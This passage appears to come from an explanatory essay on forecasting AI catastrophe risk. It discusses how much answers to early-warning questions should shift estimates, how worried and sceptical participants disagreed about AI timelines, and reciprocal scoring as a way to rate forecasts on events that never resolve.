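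It is hard for any question to do much better, because forecasters shouldn't expect an answer to raise or lower their estimates on average. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant whose estimate is 25% and an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, these average 25%, where she started. If she expected the answer to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now. The same is true of a sceptic. If the two agree on the event's chance of happening, they should expect the gap between them to be just as wide afterwards, on average, so a question can be expected to narrow it only if they disagree about that chance.

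The worried and sceptical groups differed most about the period after 2030. Both thought AI would very probably exceed human performance at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, fairly close to the sceptics' 30%. Participants had chosen their reference classes before the project began. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

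With only 22 participants, the project may have missed better questions. The 5% is also an average, so a striking result could still change someone's view a lot. The project found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Being influenced by peers may be sensible, since they can notice new evidence, but it also means that when ten worried experts agree, a funder is getting fewer than ten independent opinions.

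A researcher can do this test alone by writing down several events that might happen by 2030 and what her estimate would become after each. If none of these events would change her estimate much, her forecast may still be right, but she can't cite how they turn out as evidence for it.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring forecasters on distant dangers by using a group of early-warning questions instead of a single one. In 2015, for example, experts chose three early signs that AI would disrupt white-collar work by about 2040. They wanted each sign to be closely related to that outcome but only weakly related to the others, since signs that always appear together give little more information than one alone. The AI benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament had this weakness.

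Their other proposal, reciprocal scoring, needs no outcome. The organisers choose people with excellent forecasting records and divide them at random into two teams. Each team predicts the other's median forecast. If one team's median chance of an engineered pandemic in the next 25 years is 4%, a member of the other team who predicted 5% scores better than one who predicted 15%. Forecasters get their results within days, and the organisers can use the method for things that never have an outcome, such as which questions are worth asking and which policies would reduce a risk most.

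Karger and colleagues argue that scoring a team on how well it predicts another team's answers can reward finding the truth rather than guessing what is popular. If the other team is able and working hard to find the truth, the best way to predict its answers is to do the same. The rules have to prevent shortcuts, because two teams that secretly agreed to answer 10% to everything would both get perfect scores. Karger and colleagues report that these scores agree closely with ordinary accuracy scores on short-range questions, but they recommend trusting the method only where it reduces noise or bias or helps to predict real events.

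In the experiments with golfers and mental arithmetic, participants' closeness to the group's average answer predicted their accuracy better than CWS did, with correlations of 0.89 for putting and 0.70 for arithmetic. But those groups were skilled enough for their average to be roughly right. On the AI research ideas that Wen and colleagues tested, the majority opinion of five researchers was no more accurate than a coin toss, so someone who predicted that majority perfectly would have learned nothing about which idea worked.

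For AI catastrophe, the result would depend on who was on the other team. A good forecaster would answer about 20% if predicting the 11 worried participants and about 0.12% if predicting the sceptics, and would get an excellent score either way. Choosing only people with good short-range records doesn't solve this, because in the 2022 tournament those records were unrelated to people's views on extinction. The worried researcher could still learn from taking part. If she predicts the sceptics' answers badly, she probably hasn't understood their reasons, and she should find out what they are before asking a funder to disregard them.
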